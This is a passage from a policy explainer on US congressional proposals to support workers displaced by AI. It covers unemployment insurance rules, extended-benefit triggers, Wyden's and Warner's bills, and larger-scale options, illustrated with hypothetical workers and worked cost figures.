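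### Where the bill stands

Steptoe still listed both versions as "Introduced" on 3 August 2026. The House bill had gained one more Democratic sponsor by June, but Congress's record showed no action after its referral to five committees. Those committees do not include Ways and Means, which would have to approve most changes to taxes and unemployment insurance.

Obernolte has since put much of his effort into the larger Great American AI Act, whose discussion draft contains no commission. The draft would instead have the Labor Department's research hub publish a report on policy options, including changes to unemployment insurance and the tax code, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The hub could not negotiate a bill between the parties.

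The commission's best chance of being created is probably as a section of an annual defense bill, which is how Congress created the commission it is modeled on. At $5.25 million, it would cost too little for many members to object.

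## Support for workers that the six bills leave out

None of the six bills would raise unemployment benefits or make them last longer, although the commission could recommend either. GovAI lists stronger unemployment insurance, adjustable labor policies, and plans for drastic change among the gaps for later laws to fill. Since July 2026, several Democratic senators have proposed longer benefits or new funds for displaced workers.

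### How unemployment insurance works

States run unemployment insurance within federal rules. They decide who qualifies, how much to pay and for how long, and they tax employers to fund the benefits. The federal government pays for administration and usually covers at least half of any extended benefits during a recession, according to the Economic Policy Institute.

To qualify, people must have earned enough during a recent 12-month "base period" and lost their job through no fault of their own. They must also look for work, unless they are in state-approved training. The reason for the layoff doesn't matter, so someone replaced by a chatbot gets the same benefit as someone laid off because their employer lost a big customer.

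Most states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*, but a few, including Florida, stop at about 12 when unemployment is low. The weekly payment is typically around half of a person's former wages, up to a cap, so well-paid office workers get a much smaller share of their former pay.

Graduates who never find a first job get no unemployment insurance (UI), because they have no earnings in the base period. A graduate laid off from a café job could claim UI, but her benefit would be a fraction of her café wages. If AI mainly slows hiring, UI misses many of the people AI hurts. UI also excludes most freelancers.

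The base period can also exclude people who recently started working. Suppose Larkfield, the invented insurer, hired a trainee in September 2027 and laid her off on 1 March 2028. The standard base period would run from October 2026 to September 2027, so only one month of her pay would count, which is probably too little to qualify. Many states have a fallback rule that counts more recent pay.

### Extending benefits automatically

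In recessions, Congress has usually passed temporary laws to extend unemployment benefits. This works only if Congress acts in time. After the Great Recession, party disputes let the extra benefits lapse while unemployment was nearly 10 percent, according to Senator Bennet's office (2024). An automatic trigger avoids such gaps because the law sets the unemployment rate at which extra weeks begin.

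A federal program called Extended Benefits has included a trigger for extra weeks of unemployment benefits since 1970. In states that have adopted the most responsive version of the trigger, people get 13 more weeks if unemployment has averaged at least 6.5 percent over three months, or 20 if it has averaged at least 8 percent. The average must also be at least 10 percent higher than in the same months of either of the previous two years.

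Denise, the hypothetical service agent, loses her job at Larkfield on 1 March 2028 and retrains as a medical assistant. Suppose her state has adopted this trigger and had an unemployment rate of 4 percent in both previous years.

| State unemployment when her regular benefits run out | Total weeks | Benefits end |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6.5% | 26 | End of August 2028 |
| 6.5% to 7.9% | 39 | End of November 2028 |
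| 8% or more | 46 | Mid-January 2029 |

Her course finishes at the end of November. If the unemployment rate were 6.5 percent, her benefits would last almost exactly until then. At 6.4 percent, they would stop three months earlier, though she would need the money just as much.

Many states have not adopted this version. Their extended benefits generally depend on the "insured" unemployment rate, which counts only people drawing regular benefits. That rate must reach at least 5 percent. Nationally, it peaked at about 5 percent in 2009, when ordinary unemployment was above 9 percent. Graduates looking for a first job count toward the ordinary rate but not the insured one, so this older trigger would be especially slow to respond if AI mainly reduced hiring.

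The comparison with earlier years is also a potential problem, because it could end extended benefits while unemployment is still high. If AI pushed unemployment from 4 to 8.5 percent and it stayed there, after about two years the rate would no longer be 10 percent higher than in the earlier years, and the benefits would stop. The rule suits temporary recessions better than a lasting loss of jobs.

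The National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for better benefits, also wants more responsive triggers. Its paper *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers* cites an estimate that each dollar of benefits paid in a downturn produces $1.90 of economic growth, because unemployed people quickly spend the money on necessities.

### Wyden's draft bill

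Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) on 23 October. Three other Democrats back it, including Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) calls the bill draft legislation, although reporters wrote that Wyden had introduced it.

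The bill would double benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Blake puts the trigger at 8.5 percent unemployment. "Double" is a little misleading, because Denise could already get 46 weeks at that rate in a state with the most responsive trigger. If 52 weeks is the total, she would gain only six weeks.

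The 52 weeks may instead come on top of the regular 26. Blake also mentions 26 weeks of support during retraining, and cites a Roll Call report that income support could last up to two years. The three periods total 104 weeks, which matches that two-year figure. If the 52 weeks are additional, Denise could draw regular and extended benefits for 78 weeks, until the end of August 2029.

The bill would also change regular benefits, regardless of the unemployment rate. Every state would have to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits and replace at least 75 percent of a worker's pay in the highest-paid quarter of the base period, up to the state's cap. The cap would have to be at least two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage.

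Suppose this average is $1,200 a week, making the lowest allowed cap $800, and the state now replaces half of wages up to $500.

| | Denise, who earned $800 a week | A claims manager who earned $2,000 a week |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit today | $400 (50%) | $500 (25%) |
| Benefit under Wyden's draft | $600 (75%) | $800 (40%) |

States would have until 1 January 2028 to comply. They would have a strong reason to, because the bill adds its standards to the conditions for a federal tax credit for employers. Employers in a state that meets the conditions generally pay $42 a year in federal unemployment tax for each worker, and without the credit they would pay $420. The federal government would pay the full cost of extended benefits, but states would have to fund the larger regular benefits, presumably by raising their own taxes on employers.

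A new "jobseeker's allowance" would support gig workers and others whom unemployment insurance doesn't cover, which could include new graduates. Another new program, "Transition Wages," would help people displaced by AI while they retrain, since ordinary benefits don't last long enough. Michael Ryan, a finance expert whom Blake interviewed, praised Wyden for recognizing that "finding another job and rebuilding a career are two very different problems."

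Transition Wages would help Denise more than a trigger would, because her course will probably outlast her regular benefits in a good economy. The bill would also create a pilot scholarship program. Wyden has drafted a separate tax on data centers to pay for help for workers, so Congress could pass either the benefits or the tax without the other.

### Must workers prove that AI took their job?

To get ordinary benefits, Denise has to show only that Larkfield laid her off, but somebody would have to decide whether AI displaced her before she could get Transition Wages.

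The PREPARE Act would pay for a study of this problem. Section 402, in the text that AGORA archived, authorizes $1 million to examine a possible Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program, drawing on the old program for workers who lost jobs to imports. The study would help design the program but would not create it. DOL would have a year to arrange the study and two years to publish it.

The study would have to propose answers to questions such as these:

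- How much evidence should a worker need, and which data would help?
- Should people apply individually or as a group?
- Could DOL give preliminary approval while it investigates?
- Could DOL use AI to help decide the applications?
- What would each design cost?

These choices interact. Larkfield, for example, laid off 75 people from policy processing because of AI and falling sales. AI caused 25 of the losses, but nobody could say which 25, so workers applying individually could not show that AI caused theirs. A group application could work, but all 75 would probably be rejected if the law required AI to be the main cause. If AI only had to be an important cause, all 75 would probably qualify, including those who would have lost their jobs to falling sales anyway.

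Preliminary approval is a promising idea because a worker can't wait a year for rent money. DOL would have to decide whether people must repay their benefits if it approves them and later rejects their claims. If Denise had to repay 20 weeks of benefits at $400 a week, she would owe $8,000, and that risk might put her off applying. Letting people keep the money would cost more but be fairer to those who applied honestly.

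The section covers "job-seekers impacted by artificial intelligence" as well as workers who have lost jobs, so the study could consider graduates. Their cases would be even harder to prove, since no employer laid them off. The section also calls for the study to cover randomized pilots and ways to steer people toward jobs that AI is unlikely to disrupt soon. That would give Congress better evidence than it had when it designed the trade program.

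### Warner's transition fund

Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* would not require workers to show that AI was the "sole or primary cause" of their trouble. Instead, DOL would identify priority groups using data such as unemployment claims, wage records and hiring trends.

The priority groups include people on unemployment benefits, dislocated workers, people whose hours or pay have fallen, and recent graduates facing a decline in hiring. They also include workers in occupations exposed to "technological change, animation" (presumably meant to be "automation") or AI. Anyone who wants to move into an in-demand occupation can also qualify if they face some disruption and need help. These broad criteria make it easy to include the right people but give little guidance on who should come first if money is short.

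The fund could pay for training accounts, partnerships like those behind the successful sectoral programs, and services such as child care, housing and transport. It could pilot wage insurance or extra unemployment benefits. Employers could get grants to retrain or reassign staff, but would first have to commit to targets, consult the workers involved and accept that the government could take the money back. The fund could also pay states to add job titles, hours and work locations to their wage records, which the PREPARE Act would not do.

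Some tuition grants would cover only part of a course's cost. A student would pay a third on enrolling and another third if they didn't finish. On a $6,000 course, someone who dropped out because a parent fell ill would pay $4,000 in total. The rule would discourage people from enrolling casually, but it could also deter those with little savings.

The money would come from ending "bonus depreciation" for AI data centers, a tax rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they start using it. Without the rule, they would spread the deduction over several years. The government would collect more tax at first and less later, so this source could shrink quickly. If companies installed $1 billion of new servers in AI data centers every year and paid the 21 percent corporate rate, the change would raise these amounts under the usual depreciation schedule for computers.

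| Year after enactment | Extra tax collected |
|---|---|
| 1 | $168 million |
| 2 | $101 million |
| 3 | $60 million |
| 4 | $36 million |
| 5 | $12 million |

Revenue would hold up better if investment kept growing. But if a slump in AI investment caused a recession, the fund's income would fall just as more people needed help. The fund also could not pay out money automatically, because Congress would have to approve the spending in its regular spending laws.

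The program would end after five years unless Congress extended it. Senator Warner expects significant displacement in traditional white-collar work over the next two to five years (Senator Warner's office, 2026). If it comes toward the end of that period, the fund would close just as the need peaked. Between the fourth and fifth years, DOL would have to advise Congress on whether to continue the program and which labor market indicators to base that decision on.

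### Other proposals

CBS News reported that many of the recent bills on AI and jobs focus on training. By August, Democrats had roughly half a dozen competing approaches to AI, according to NOTUS's *Democrats’ Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges*.

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) would tax large technology companies to pay for an "AI Horizon Fund" that supports job training, paid work leading to a credential, and a stronger safety net. Kelly's office collected endorsements of the bill, including one from Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, who welcomed help for workers "from those just starting out to those displaced mid-career".

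Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wants the government to fund temporary paid jobs for the roughly 2 million long-term unemployed (Brown, 2026, *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers*). BLS counts people as long-term unemployed after 27 weeks, about when regular benefits run out in most states. Unlike longer benefits, a job would give them recent experience to show employers.

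### Help for everyone or only for workers displaced by AI

The two main proposals differ from today's UI in whom they help and when they would expand.

| | UI today | Wyden's draft | Warner's fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must AI be the cause? | No | Only for Transition Wages | No need to prove it was the sole or main cause |
| Graduates with no work history | Excluded | Perhaps covered by the jobseeker's allowance | A priority group |
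| Support expands when | State unemployment passes a trigger | State unemployment passes a new trigger | Data center investment grows and Congress releases the money |

The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, from October 2026, favors better benefits for people who lose a job for any reason. It warns that it would be hard to define who qualifies for a separate AI program and that Congress might not renew it, both of which were problems with the trade program.

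The best argument for a separate program for workers who lose jobs to AI is that it would cost less than covering everyone who is long-term unemployed. Paying $450 a week for 26 more weeks would cost $11,700 per person. At that rate, covering the 142,393 job cuts that employers blamed on AI from January to November 2026 would cost about $1.7 billion, compared with $23.4 billion for all 2 million long-term unemployed people. A program limited to AI job losses might also be easier to fund with a tax on AI companies.

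But the lower cost comes partly from leaving out people AI has harmed. New York employers have blamed none of their layoffs on AI, so a program that relied on their notices would have helped nobody there. It would also be hard to explain to two laid-off workers with the same skills and savings why only the one whose employer mentioned AI gets another six months of income. Benefits that don't depend on the cause of a layoff are the better foundation, and Congress could add retraining support for anyone whose occupation is shrinking.

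### Is it too soon for larger benefits?

Unemployment was 4 percent in November 2026, and Blake notes that widespread job losses from AI have not yet appeared. Some experts in *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* expect AI to change people's tasks more than it causes mass unemployment. If they are right, Congress could spend heavily to address mass unemployment that never happens.

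The objection is weak against automatic triggers. Each percentage point of unemployment represents about 1.7 million people, so a rise from 4 to 8.5 percent would put nearly 8 million more out of work. The extra weeks of benefits would cost almost nothing unless that happened, and few people would then call the response premature, whether or not AI was to blame.

It is stronger against Wyden's permanent changes. Raising Denise's benefit from $400 to $600 a week would cost $5,200 over 26 weeks, even if AI never displaced another worker. Higher and longer benefits also lead some people to take more time to find a job, which can be useful if they find a better one but adds to the cost. There is a good case for these changes, but Congress would need to base it mainly on how poorly UI serves people now.

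*Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for failing to help workers today. Better computer systems for unemployment benefits also take years to build, so waiting could leave states unprepared. When the pandemic hit in 2020, many states' computers could not easily calculate a percentage of each person's wages, so Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's unemployment benefits, and many people got more than they had earned at work. Better systems would be useful in any recession.

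Wyden's draft would be hard to pass because it has no Republican sponsor and Republicans control the Finance Committee. Like the six bills, it would have to start again in January if it hasn't passed by then.

### A say in how employers use AI

Unions and their allies object that much of the debate starts too late, after an employer has decided how to use AI. In spring 2026, 40 organizations wrote to Congress about employers' power over workers, and two more joined later. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) includes the letter. The signers, who include several civil rights groups and the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, worry about discrimination, loss of privacy and threats to workers' rights as well as lost jobs.

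The letter supports better labor market data, so it doesn't reject the measurement bills. But an AI percentage on a layoff notice would not let workers change the employer's decision. For people who keep their jobs, software may now set their pace of work or monitor their calls, and none of the six bills would limit that.

Unions can bargain over how employers use AI. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, whose western branch signed the letter, won a contract that bars studios from requiring writers to use AI and makes studios tell writers when material they are given was generated by AI. Larkfield's service agents might have bargained for a slower rollout, with the chatbot taking over calls as people retired or moved to other jobs. That could have protected Denise's income better than any retraining grant, though it would have delayed Larkfield's savings.

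Only about 6 percent of private-sector workers belong to unions, so most could not negotiate such terms. Warner's fund would require employers to consult workers, but only if they apply for its grants. An employer that only wanted to cut staff could avoid the requirement by not applying. The letter calls for federal "guardrails" without proposing a specific rule, such as a duty to consult workers before introducing AI that will eliminate their jobs. It also calls for federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, whereas the draft Great American AI Act would block some state laws.

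### If AI replaced workers on a much larger scale

Unemployment insurance pays people while they look for another job, so it works badly if there are few jobs to find. In *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, Monroe (2026) argues that sweeping job losses would require other policies.

The cost alone would strain unemployment insurance. At 20 percent unemployment, the top of the range that Senator Josh Hawley cited, about 34 million people would be out of work. If half of them drew $450 a week for a year, benefits would cost almost $400 billion. States fund regular benefits by taxing employers' payrolls, which would shrink as people lost their jobs, and the Economic Policy Institute says many state programs are already chronically underfunded.

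One alternative is a guaranteed income. Paying $12,000 a year to each of roughly 270 million adults would cost about $3.2 trillion, more than half of what the federal government now collects in a year. The payments would reach graduates, freelancers and people who had stopped looking for work, but $1,000 a month would replace less than a third of Denise's old wages. Other ideas include more public jobs than Van Hollen proposes, and a public fund that owns shares in AI companies and pays everyone a dividend. The fund would take years to build up, so it would help most if the government started it before jobs were lost.

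GovAI recommends planning for such scenarios, which the PREPARE Act's research hub could do. The hub's plans would be more useful if they specified what evidence should prompt each response. For example, Congress could agree in advance to fund public jobs if the share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs fell by three percentage points within a year. The unemployment rate would be a poor trigger because it leaves out people who have given up looking for work.
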